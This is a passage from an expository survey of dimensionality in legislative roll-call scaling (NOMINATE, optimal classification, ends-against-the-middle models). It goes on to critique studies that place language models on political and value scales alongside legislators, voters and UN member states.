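Aldrich and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves. Suppose that party loyalty determines most votes and everything else is random. Each party's internal record would then be mostly noise, and a researcher could mistake the poor fit of one dimension for evidence of many. They answer that legislators' positions are consistent over time even within parties, so the differences within a party can't be only noise. This is a good reason to believe that parties have internal structure, but it doesn't show how many dimensions that structure has. They also assumed that votes dividing a party reach the floor at random, but party leaders may try to prevent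 such votes.

NOMINATE can still be a good summary despite these problems. Aldrich and colleagues praise it for predicting so many votes with so few dimensions, but they separate that task from recovering what produced the votes. Someone who wants to predict the next party-line vote can use one dimension and ignore the dispute, but one dimension isn't enough to predict how Democrats would split on a new subject.

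### Constraint or party discipline?

The simulations need only a gap in preferences, but real parties also have leaders who reward loyalty. The political scientist Frances Lee reviewed the content of Senate roll calls and argued that much of the single dimension comes from "teamsmanship", in which members oppose a proposal because the other party supports it. Aldrich and colleagues recount that votes to distribute money, with no apparent ideological content, still line up on the left-right dimension whenever they divide the parties. Abortion was once unrelated to that dimension but began to line up with it after the parties took opposite sides.

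Constraint and teamsmanship can produce identical voting records, so distinguishing them requires evidence from settings where party pressure is weak. The Confederate Congress, discussed earlier, is one such setting. Jeffery Jenkins compared its House with the US House, where parties were stronger, but a wartime legislature also differs from the US House in other ways. Mark Hurwitz and colleagues found several dimensions in 1990s votes on agricultural spending, where party leaders were less likely to apply pressure.

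Defenders of the ideological reading can point to the order in which senators announced their votes on the Bork nomination, which party loyalty alone doesn't explain. If legislators only followed party instructions, it would also be hard to explain why their positions within their parties are so stable. Ideology and party pressure probably both affect votes, but a single scaling of all members cannot determine how much each contributes.

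Leibon and colleagues tried to separate the party division from any structure beneath it. Their method sorts legislators into clusters with similar voting records and describes each legislator as a weighted mix of the clusters' average votes. It then subtracts that description from the record and looks for clusters in what remains, repeating the process until the remainder looks random. Each round produces one layer. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first layer was essentially a single line between the parties, and the second grouped senators in ways that cut across party. In the Senate of 1963–64, the first layer did not fit on a line, and the second again followed issues rather than party. In the Senate of 1941–42, the first layer also needed more than a line, but they detected no second layer.

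These results suggest that a few dimensions can describe the largest divisions, but that the full record needs more. They also show how easily a researcher could stop adding dimensions too soon. *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (Chen, Ying and Zhang, 2020) placed senators and roll calls from the same 2003–04 Senate on one map and found that most points lay close to a single line from liberal to conservative. That line is a fair description of the whole chamber, but it does not show the second layer.

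### Counting five dimensions or more

Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes with an Empirical Application*, challenged the low count. They found at least five dimensions using a model in which the probability of a yea vote is a weighted sum of a legislator's positions. They concluded that legislators vote on more than ideology and that issue-specific attributes matter a good deal.

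Part of the disagreement comes from the mathematics. Weighted sums are a poor fit for abrupt switches between yes and no. In the five-model example, a single line predicts every answer to the four lying items, but a method that adds up weighted positions needs four components to reproduce the answers exactly. Some of the extra factors in a linear analysis could therefore be pieces of a single sharp division.

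The two methods are also more alike than the difference in their dimension counts suggests. Leibon and colleagues note that if a researcher fixes the number of dimensions in advance, Heckman and Snyder's approach produces a map close to Poole and Rosenthal's. The dispute is mainly over whether the later factors are real and large enough to matter.

Whether a low-dimensional account of voting is adequate depends on what the researcher wants to use it for. Many theories of legislatures rely on the median voter, the member in the middle of a single line, whose preferred policy can beat any alternative in a majority vote. According to Aldrich and colleagues, the slightest departure from a single dimension can eliminate this median and invalidate many of the theories' results. Heckman and Snyder concluded that they had found too many dimensions for the median voter model to describe Congress.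 A second dimension that adds one percentage point to predictive accuracy may therefore be negligible for forecasting but still invalidate a theory that assumes only one.

### Bill by bill

Most scalings pool all the votes in a two-year Congress, which can hide patterns specific to one bill. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) analyzed votes from the 84th to 110th Congresses (1955 to 2008) separately by bill and by policy area. They used optimal classification, the method that counts errors over all possible cuts, and measured how much each added dimension reduced the errors. Most major bills were multidimensional in both chambers. As they pooled more votes, they found fewer dimensions, and the liberal-conservative one became more dominant.

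A pooled voting record can hide divisions that are large within individual bills. Suppose a legislature holds ten votes on each of ten bills. On every bill, five votes follow the left-right line and the other five follow a division found only on that bill, such as dairy states against the rest. Within a bill, the local division explains as many votes as the left-right line. Across all 100 votes, the left-right line explains 50 and each local division only 5. A researcher would see one large dimension and ten that look like noise, even though half of the votes had nothing to do with the large one.

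A single bill usually has few votes to analyze. Three votes can never need more than three dimensions, and a few random errors can make a second dimension look important. A gain in fit on one bill is convincing only if it is larger than chance would produce. The bill-level results are therefore better evidence that pooling bills hides structure than evidence for any particular number of dimensions.

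Appropriations bills, which set government spending, are a useful case because they recur every year and attract many votes. Michael Crespin and David Rohde examined all roll calls on the 13 annual appropriations bills across eight Congresses and found that representatives did not line up in the same order in every subject area. Ringenberg (2012), in *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, reports that the differences were distinct for the military, foreign affairs and agriculture.

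These results support Clausen's claim about separate policy areas, which Poole and Rosenthal had rejected after testing it on the 1977–78 House. Ringenberg objects that one Congress is a poor test of a claim based on the years 1953 to 1964, especially since Clausen expected the areas to change over time. Ringenberg adds that Clausen wanted to describe how members decide, while Poole and Rosenthal wanted scores that classify votes well.

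### Which questions reach a vote

The votes used in a scaling are also not a random sample of the issues legislators disagree about, because party leaders and committees decide which proposals reach the floor and can hold back those that would split their own side.

One way around this filter is to look at cosponsorship, an earlier stage in which any member can sign on as a supporter of a bill, whether or not it comes to a vote. Talbert and Potoski, in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, compared cosponsoring with floor voting and argued that the shape of the agenda changes between the two stages. According to Ringenberg, they found distinct preferences on as many as four dimensions in the cosponsoring data. But cosponsoring takes little effort and is partly symbolic, so some of the extra dimensions may reflect the causes members like to advertise to their voters.

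The number of dimensions that appear also depends on the type of vote. Ringenberg measured this with the angle of the cutting line that separates yeas from nays on NOMINATE's two-dimensional map. A vertical line means that only the left-right dimension matters for a vote, and a horizontal line means that only the second dimension does. During the Clinton presidency, the parties held together on procedural votes even on subjects that usually divided them. On votes that changed the content of a bill, members were more likely to vote their own positions on the issue. A Congress with many procedural votes would therefore look more one-dimensional than a Congress with the same members and many amendments.

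Barack Obama's health care reform is an example. About 40 Democrats in the House threatened to block the bill because they feared it would pay for abortions, so Speaker Nancy Pelosi had to allow a vote on an amendment restricting abortion funding. The amendment passed with the support of 64 Democrats. Some of them had more liberal scores than Obama, including Dave Obey and Jim Oberstar, who both strongly supported the reform itself. Their position on the left-right line predicted their vote on health care but not on abortion. If Pelosi had been able to avoid the amendment, the roll calls on this bill would not have shown that Democrats were divided over abortion.

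### Government against opposition

Scaling votes in the British House of Commons can rank members in the wrong order even when it reproduces the votes. In *UK OC OK?*, Spirling and McLean (2007) applied optimal classification to the modern Commons and found that the resulting rankings were misleading. They used simulations and qualitative evidence to trace the problem to the way government and opposition vote against each other.

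A one-dimensional account of voting can mislead when the opposition votes strategically against nearly everything the government proposes, while rebels in the governing party vote sincerely against policies they dislike. Suppose a Labour government proposes a modest increase in welfare spending. Conservatives vote no because they are the opposition, and a few Labour members on the far left vote no because the increase is too small. After many such votes, the left-wing rebels have agreed with the Conservatives more often than their loyal colleagues have, so the scaling places them closer to the Conservatives. The resulting line measures support for the government. A reader who takes it for a left-right scale would wrongly conclude that the most left-wing Labour members are to the right of their loyal colleagues.

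A party's voting record can change a lot with its institutional role. Between 1992 and 1997, Labour and the Scottish National Party (SNP) were both in opposition in the Commons and voted differently on only 4% of bills. Two years later, in the first Scottish Parliament, the SNP was the main opposition to Labour, and the two parties disagreed much more often. Their underlying views are unlikely to have diverged that much so quickly.

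Spirling and McLean recommend that researchers take strategic voting seriously when interpreting scalings of the Commons, but don't conclude that they should give up scaling it. A line that separates government from opposition is still a good summary of how members vote, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of their beliefs.

### When both extremes oppose the middle

The same confusion can occur in the US Congress without strategic voting. Standard scaling assumes that the probability of a yea vote only rises or only falls along the line. This assumption fails when members at both ends reject a compromise for opposite reasons.

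The standard method can find too many dimensions when legislators at both extremes vote against the middle. Suppose five legislators stand at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the middle three vote yea. No single cut separates the yeas from the nays, and the best one makes one error. Adding a second dimension equal to the square of each position (4, 1, 0, 1 and 4) removes the error, since everyone below 2 on that dimension votes yea. A researcher would then count two dimensions, although a single number gives each legislator's position. A gap between parties has the opposite effect and makes the method find too few dimensions.

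Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, fitted a model that allows for such votes. It divides each answer into two hypothetical ones, so that a member can vote nay from the left or nay from the right, and likewise for yea. If $x$ is the member's position minus the point on the line where support is highest, the probability of a yea is

$$P(\text{yea}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(x-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2x-\tau)}}{1 + e^{\alpha(x-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2x-\tau)} + e^{3\alpha x}}$$

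The two terms in the numerator stand for the two kinds of yea. The 1 in the denominator stands for a nay from the left, and the last term stands for a nay from the right. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote depends on position, and $\tau$ sets the width of the region of support. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = -1$, the probability of a yea is 73% at the peak, 57% at a distance of 1 in either direction, 29% at 2 and 12% at 3. If the peak lies far outside the range of members, the curve only rises or only falls across that range, and the model behaves like a standard one.

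They applied it to 438 members and 846 roll calls of the 2019–2020 House. NOMINATE had placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, widely seen as one of the most left-wing members, among the most conservative Democrats. It also placed Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib on the conservative side of their party. All four had often voted with Republicans against bills that the four considered not liberal enough. For example, Republicans objected to one bill to avert a government shutdown because it did not fund a border wall, while liberal Democrats objected because it did too little to cut money for border detention facilities. The new model placed the four at the liberal end.

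Nearly 17% of roll calls in that House showed this pattern. Between 2007 and 2020, the share in the House and Senate ranged from about one in ten to one in three. Yet the new model fit the votes only slightly better overall than a standard ideal-point model. The average log probability per vote was −0.10 in the new model and −0.11 in the standard one, and both correspond to a typical probability of about 0.90. A scaling can therefore predict almost all votes well while badly misplacing the few members who interest the researcher most.

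In a 1997 book, Poole and Rosenthal had already looked for such votes by allowing two cuts per roll call instead of one, and they found little improvement in classification. The two findings are compatible, since the gain can be small across all members even when the errors are large for a few. The choice of Congress also matters, because the pattern depends on having members at the extremes who are willing to vote against their party.

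Another objection is that the new model only mistakes a second dimension for opposition from both ends. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 100 respondents and 400 items with two ordinary dimensions, and their model recovered the first dimension almost perfectly, without producing false opposition from both ends. They concede that the model could still make this mistake if the second dimension is itself related to extremity, such as party loyalty that weakens toward the edges of a party. Votes alone would not distinguish these cases, and their argument for placing the four Democrats on the left rests partly on what the members said about their votes.

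The problem also arises outside legislatures. In a Supreme Court case about a Maryland tax, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented from the right while Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan dissented from the left. A standard model treated the case as almost unrelated to ideology. In a survey, people may disagree with the statement that current immigration enforcement is fine because they want more of it or because they want less. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gave 2,621 people ten statements about immigration, including some of this kind, the scores from the new model and a standard one correlated at 0.936. The new scores correlated only slightly better with people's descriptions of their own ideology (0.627 compared with 0.618). Such statements have little effect on the scores when a questionnaire also contains plenty of statements that people would reject from only one side.

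### Conditions for failure

A description of voting with one or two dimensions is likely to fail or mislead under any of the following conditions:

- **Distant blocs.** Two groups stand far apart on several subjects, and the researcher scales them together. The count comes out too low.
- **Discipline or strategy.** Members vote with their side whatever they think of the proposal. The dimension then measures loyalty, and rebels can end up on the wrong side of their party.
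- **Pooled subjects.** Many small divisions, each confined to one subject, disappear behind the one division that all subjects share.
- **A filtered agenda.** Someone keeps the most divisive questions within a group from reaching a vote.
- **No stable groups or bundles.** Positions on one subject don't predict positions on others, as in the Confederate House. Even several dimensions may then fit poorly.
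- **Opposition from both ends.** Respondents give the same answer for opposite reasons. The count can come out too high, or extreme members can appear moderate.
- **A mismatched method.** A linear method splits one sharp yes/no division into several factors, which also makes the count too high.

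## What happens when language models are scaled like legislators and voters?

Researchers usually apply these methods to language models by adding the models as extra rows to a table of human votes or survey answers, then scaling the humans and models together. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. The current version of the study, from 2026, covers 43 models. The researchers use "ideology" only for the pattern of positions a model expresses in a given role, much as roll-call scaling describes votes and not beliefs.

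### Three settings

For Congress, the prompt told each model to pretend to be a member of the House and to choose yea, nay or abstain on 1,221 floor votes held since January 2007. The researchers left out procedural votes because it is hard to give a model enough context for them. They put the models' answers in a table with the votes of 1,327 senators and representatives, and scaled the table with NOMINATE in two dimensions.

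For the Supreme Court, the models ruled on 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 by choosing one side, the other, or neither. Sixteen justices served in that period, but individual justices' votes exist for only 1,444 of the cases. The researchers fitted a one-dimensional ideal-point model and used Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg to fix which end was conservative and which was liberal.

For the comparison with voters, the models answered 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, while pretending to be US voters. In a PCA of the combined answers, the first component explained 32% of the variation. As with the four lying items, the other 68% does not necessarily come from further dimensions. The 32% also describes the voters much more than the models, because the models made up only about 40 of the 60,000 rows.

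### Where the models landed

On the congressional scale, the models scored to the left of the typical Republican and covered nearly the whole range between the parties. Most also fell outside the Republican range on the second axis, which Aldahoul and colleagues interpret as civil rights and social justice. On the Supreme Court scale, every model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. In the voter survey, where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, every model had a negative score, and even the most conservative models were more liberal than the average female respondent.

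The models' order also changed. These are the models that Aldahoul and colleagues name at each end:

| Setting | Most conservative models | Most liberal models |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, GPT 5.4 | Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE, Calme 3.3 3B |
| Supreme Court | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Calme 3.3 3B |
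| Voter survey | Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Phi 3.5 MoE | GPT 4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B, Gemma 27B |

The models' left-right order in Congress agrees fairly well with their order on the Court. But GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models in both of those settings and among the most liberal in the voter survey. Phi 3.5 MoE moves in the opposite direction between Congress and the survey, and Nemotron 3 120B moves from one end of the order to the other between the Court and the survey. If a single left-right position determined each model's answers in every setting, the order should stay the same apart from noise.

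### Why the order changes

Noise explains some of the results. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, has no meaningful position in Congress. The researchers checked stability on an earlier list of models and the votes of one Congress by shuffling the order of the answer options. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.10 on the bills, so its votes depended on the order of the options, but its Court answers were stable, at 0.96. Phi 3.5 MoE scored 0.66 on bills and 0.76 on the 2022 survey, which is shaky but well above chance.

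The role in the prompt seems to matter less, at least in the survey. The researchers asked the survey questions again with different wordings and compared the answers with the original ones:

| Change to the prompt | Average kappa, 33 models |
|---|---|
| Different verb ("imagine", "state", "indicate") | 0.77 |
| No role at all | 0.72 |
| Answer "as an LLM" | 0.62 |

Dropping the role changed the answers only slightly more than rewording the instruction did. But these averages cover only models that took a position on at least half of the items under every wording, which excludes all three models that switched ends. Without the role, GLM 5 Turbo gave no usable answers. When the prompt kept the voter role and changed only the verb, it gave usable answers to only about 19% of the items. Nemotron 3 120B gave usable answers to 61% under the same rewordings, with a kappa of 0.29. The wording checks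 are therefore good evidence that most models' survey positions are stable, but they provide little evidence about the models with the largest reversals.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference in items. A survey question about banning assault rifles has an obvious political direction, while a bill or a court case often doesn't, and Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that this is why the models' votes on bills and cases scatter. This is plausible, but the role, the items and the human comparison group all differed between settings. Separating their effects would require testing each role with each set of items, for example by giving the survey questions to models in the role of a legislator.

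A left-right score from one setting therefore shouldn't be applied to another without checking. But the reversals are weaker evidence for several stable dimensions than they appear, because two of the three models involved give barely consistent answers to the survey.

### What joint scaling measures

Scaling models together with people gives the models' scores a familiar meaning. It also helps because about 40 models are too few to estimate the loadings of 46 questions precisely. However, the people's answers largely determine the axes.

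For PCA, this follows from how the pooled variation breaks down. If models make up a share $\pi$ of the rows, the covariance matrix of the whole table is

$$\Sigma = (1-\pi)\,\Sigma_{\text{people}} + \pi\,\Sigma_{\text{models}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the average model and the average person. In the voter survey, $\pi$ is 41 out of 60,041, or about 0.07%. Suppose the models' answers varied 100 times as much as the voters' along some direction. The pooled variance in that direction would be only 7% higher than if the models had varied no more than the voters did. PCA would find almost exactly the same axes without the models, and then score each model by how much its answers resemble those of Republican or Democratic voters.

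A liberal-conservative axis can therefore miss differences that exist only between models. If half of the models supported gun control and opposed immigration, and the other half did the reverse, the two groups could receive the same score despite their large disagreement, because few voters combine positions in these ways.

The balance differs in the other two settings. Models make up about 3% of the rows in the Congress data but a larger share of the votes, since no legislator voted on everything. In the Supreme Court data, 40 models outnumber 16 justices. The justices cast at most about 13,000 votes on the 1,444 cases, while the models gave up to 70,000 answers. The Court axis may therefore describe differences between models as much as between justices, although the justices still come out in a broadly familiar order. This is another reason the three scales need not measure the same thing.

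### Positions issue by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models on each issue separately, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median voter is near 0.30. About half of the models' positions are below 0, and only about 3% are above 1. Most models are to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most are between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

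The typical survey profile is liberal with a few exceptions, since half of the positions are beyond the liberal benchmark and 3% are beyond the conservative one. The researchers instead conclude that moderate averages hide strong positions that cancel out, which is true of some models. Mistral Large, for instance, is at −0.34 on abortion and −0.46 on immigration but 0.84 on policing, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet is at −0.21 on healthcare and 1.05 on gun control.

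The published scores for 2022 also allow a rough test of whether a model's position on one issue predicts its position on another. Healthcare is no use for this, because 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score. The scores vary most on abortion, policing and immigration. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B have values far outside the range of the other models on several issues, possibly because of how the analysis treats missing answers. For the remaining 37 models, the correlations are:

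| Pair of issues | Correlation across 37 models |
|---|---|
| Abortion and immigration | 0.52 |
| Abortion and policing | −0.11 |
| Immigration and policing | −0.05 |

Models' positions on abortion and immigration are somewhat correlated, while their positions on policing are unrelated to either. Including the other two models gives correlations of 0.57, −0.27 and −0.19. Among voters, strong Republicans are by construction more conservative than strong Democrats on all three issues. The voters' grouping of issues therefore holds only partly for the models, and a single score would poorly predict a model's answers on policing. With only four to eight questions per issue, noise could hide weaker correlations, and models from the same developer aren't independent cases.

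### Are models as inconsistent as voters?

The researchers measured inconsistency by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then computing the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61, and the median voter 0.79. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models are about as consistent as the most partisan voters.

This measure has a limitation that matters for counting dimensions. If a share $p$ of someone's answers is conservative, the variance is

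$$1-(2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

and nothing else about the answers affects it. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 18% conservative answers, and 0.79 to about 27%. In the five-model example, model C answered yes to two of the four lying items, so its variance would be 1, the maximum, although a single line predicted all of its answers. The measure shows how one-sided a respondent is. It can't distinguish a consistent centrist from someone whose answers follow no pattern.

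A second measure is how precisely an ideal-point model estimates each respondent's position. It has much the same problem, because the precision depends mainly on the position itself.

Aldahoul and colleagues measured how often members of Congress and justices voted with the majority of their own party or bloc. The median variance was 0.19 for legislators, which corresponds to voting with their party about 95% of the time, and 0.30 for justices. For the models, they measured how evenly the votes split between the Republican and Democratic majorities. The medians were 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. They describe both as essentially even splits, but only the split on cases is close to even, since 0.66 corresponds to about 79% against 21%.

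### Free conversation

The study also gave five newer models real political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. Three other models classified each reply, including ChatGPT's original, as liberal, conservative or neutral. In the 883 conversations with complete judgments, every newer model leaned more liberal than the original replies. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest net liberal lean of the five, at 7.1 percentage points, but it also had the highest share of conservative replies (13.4%) and a smaller share of neutral ones (66.2%) than any other model except Mistral Large 3. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.38.

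The issue scores did less well in a separate experiment. The researchers picked the most liberal and most conservative models on each of four issues and had 1,523 people discuss policy proposals, in many cases with one of these models. When the prompt told the model to argue its side, 60% of conversations ended on that side. When the model behaved naturally, 50% did, the rate expected by chance with two sides. The scores predict answers to survey questions, but this experiment gives little sign that they predict where an ordinary conversation ends up.

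### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond as an assistant, partly from human judgments of its answers. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They asked every question ten times, reversing the order of the answer options half the time.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey | Variance before tuning, 2022 | Variance after tuning, 2022 |
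|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The base models started near the political centre, except for Llama in 2022, which was already between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three were close to strong Democrats and to one another, so tuning can also make models from different developers resemble one another. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, which always chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first.

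They suggest that tuning also makes a model's ideology more coherent, because the variance falls. By the formula above, however, any move from an even split towards liberal answers would lower the variance. The shift to the left is well supported for these three models, but showing greater coherence would require separate evidence, such as stronger correlations between answers on different issues.

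### Voting at the United Nations

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, scaled four models together with the world's governments. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek voted on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. Each model read the full text and chose to support, abstain or oppose, without representing any country. The one-dimensional model assumes

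$$Z_{itv} = \beta_v\theta_{it} + \varepsilon_{itv}$$

where $\theta_{it}$ is the position of country or model $i$ in session $t$ and $\beta_v$ is the loading of resolution $v$. Two cut points divide $Z$ into oppose, abstain and support. Resolutions that recur over the years link the sessions, much as long-serving senators link one Congress to the next.

Researchers usually interpret the resulting dimension as closeness to the US-led international order. Compared with the positions of the Security Council's permanent members from 2001 to 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. All four models were furthest from the United States. GPT-5 was 0.25 from Russia and 2.41 from the United States, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

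The largest difference between the models is much simpler, namely how often they vote yes. Support ranged from 37.8% of resolutions for DeepSeek to 97.3% for GPT-5. Chupilkin looks closely at 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported:

| Model | Support, all resolutions | Support, 2,104 resolutions the US opposed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% |
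| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% |

The two columns are close, except for Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 agreed with Russia on these resolutions mostly because it agreed with nearly everything. An ideal-point model tends to place such a respondent somewhere in the middle of the scale, because it supports both the resolutions favored at the American end and those favored at the opposite end. That position need not reflect moderate views. The language models differ most in their general readiness to say yes, but this had little chance of becoming its own dimension because governments supplied 841,403 of the choices and the language models 22,220.

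The method also affects which country a language model most resembles. Measured by simple agreement, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini are closest to China, which also supports most adopted resolutions. The ideal-point model places them closest to Russia because it gives more weight to resolutions that divide governments.

The estimates are reliable for recent decades but less so for earlier ones. Chupilkin ran the estimation four times from separate starting points and compared the runs using $\hat R$, a statistic that is close to 1 when they agree. The threshold was 1.05, and 87.3% of the loadings met it. GPT-5's positions met it in 76 of 79 sessions and DeepSeek's in 64, and most of the failures were before 2001. A re-estimation that more closely followed the original method for scaling governments produced government positions that correlated at 0.987 with the published ones, and each model's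 nearest permanent member stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the governments' scale is sound, but it doesn't show that one dimension is enough for the models. Chupilkin warns that a model could be close to Russia overall while disagreeing sharply with it on Ukraine or human rights.

### Ready-made political tests

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) instead used existing axes. They gave 26 models three online political tests, ten times each. For nearly all the scores they list, differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation and differences between repeated runs for the rest, so a model's score on a given test is highly repeatable.

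Scores from different tests agree much less. The economic axes of the Political Compass and SapplyValues correlate at 0.55 across the models. The Compass's social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, correlates at only 0.05 with the authority axis of SapplyValues. Nearly all of the models fall in the same quadrant of the Compass. Such a narrow range weakens correlations, so the tests might agree better on a more varied group. Even so, a score that is stable across runs could still change with a different set of questions.

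### Item-response models and refusals

Item-response models, the testing version of ideal-point models, can also treat a refusal as an answer. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) first models whether a language model avoids a question, then the direction of the answers it gives. Modelling avoidance matters a great deal for some models, as ChatGPT avoided 92.55% of the questions. The fit was good, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.896. But the study covers only six models from two families, and the researchers trained some of them to be liberal or conservative as reference points, so a liberal-conservative axis will naturally fit the sample.

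Refusals may also have different causes. In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) asks whether a model that declines to argue a political position is following a safety rule or lacks the internal representations needed to reason from that perspective. If both happen, treating all refusals alike would mix differences in training with differences in ability.

*Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT* describes the multidimensional item-response model that Kabir's study builds on. The model's main dimension correlates at 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE that places legislators from different Congresses on one scale. The other dimensions depend heavily on the prior, which is the researcher's assumptions about plausible values before seeing the data. With no constraint on how an item's loadings on different dimensions relate, the recovered structure correlated at about 56% with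 the benchmark. A standard prior for correlations reduced this to about 40%, and assuming that the loadings were independent reduced it to about 10%. A very high correlation on the first dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that the model recovers the others well.

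## How many dimensions have studies of model values and behaviour found?

Political scaling mostly places language models on axes that come from people. Other researchers have looked for structure in the models' own answers and, more recently, in how models carry out tasks. Their counts range from one dominant dimension to six. Some derived the number from their data, and others chose it before collecting any.

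### Four worldviews, chosen in advance

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, based their questionnaire on Cultural Theory, which sorts social attitudes into four worldviews: hierarchy (authority and order), egalitarianism (equality), individualism (autonomy and competition) and fatalism (the belief that social conditions are inevitable). They divided each worldview into eight sub-dimensions, such as obedience to authority or belief in fate, and had GPT-4o write 20 statements for each sub-dimension. Then 28 models rated their agreement with all 640 statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

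Li and colleagues condensed the 32 sub-dimension scores into four using structural equation modeling, a relative of factor analysis in which the researcher specifies the factors beforehand. They therefore assumed the number of factors. The analysis could have shown that four factors fit badly, but it could not have produced a different number.

They also report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.99 for every worldview. Alpha measures how well the items of a scale agree with one another. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is roughly

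$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Each worldview has 160 statements, so an average correlation of only 0.1 between statements would give an alpha of 0.95. Alpha is also calculated separately for each worldview, so it doesn't show that the four worldviews are distinct. It would be just as high if all 640 statements measured a single tendency, such as readiness to agree.

The models' average answers were fairly similar. All nine models in the main results averaged above 4.2 on egalitarianism, and their averages for hierarchy ranged only from about 3.4 to 3.7. The models share support for equality, but this does little to distinguish them from one another.

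### Five factors from 693 respondents

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, drew their list of values from text written by language models instead of starting with a fixed list. They used other models to name the values in the text, then merged near-duplicates until 123 remained, including equity and thrill-seeking. For each value, they wrote a question in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. A language model then scored the models' advice on all 123 values, so the study did not rely on models' descriptions of themselves.

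The study's 693 respondents come from only 33 models. Ye and colleagues gave each model 21 instructions and counted each pairing of model and instruction as a separate respondent. One instruction was neutral, and the other 20 told the model to answer as an assistant with a particular desire, such as having an exciting life or obeying all rules and laws.

The study ran a PCA on the scores and plotted the size of each component in descending order (a scree plot). The curve bends at the fifth or sixth component. The study kept five because these gave reliable scales after some values that did not fit clearly were removed. The five factors are social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

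Ye and colleagues found that social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. They also found that the five factors can be arranged in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides, much as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges human values. In the simplest case, two coordinates can locate every point on the circle, so the five factors are not five independent dimensions.

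The instructions may have produced part of this structure. Most of them correspond to values in Schwartz's theory, such as stimulation, hedonism and conformity. Telling a model to desire excitement will probably raise its scores for adventure, boldness and thrill-seeking together. If all 33 models were identical, the 21 instructions would still produce different answers, and PCA would still find components. The count of five therefore reflects differences between the assigned roles as well as differences between models.

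Ye and colleagues measured the models' values with two sets of prompts, one from earlier psychological work and one designed to provoke unsafe answers. Within each model, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 on average, so a model's priorities stay in much the same order when the prompts change. But this result doesn't show whether the same five factors would appear in both sets. If every model put social responsibility first and risk-taking last, the correlation would be high even if the models didn't differ at all.

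On data held back for testing, the five factors had a comparative fit index of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad values and 0.23 for his ten narrower ones. On another measure, of misfit, the five factors did slightly worse than both (0.12, against 0.10 and 0.11). The five factors probably describe these answers better than Schwartz's categories do, but they still fit only moderately well.

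### Consistent preferences and converging models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began with the preferences of individual models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model they then estimated a utility for every outcome, using

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s_{xy}}\right), \qquad s_{xy}^2 = \sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

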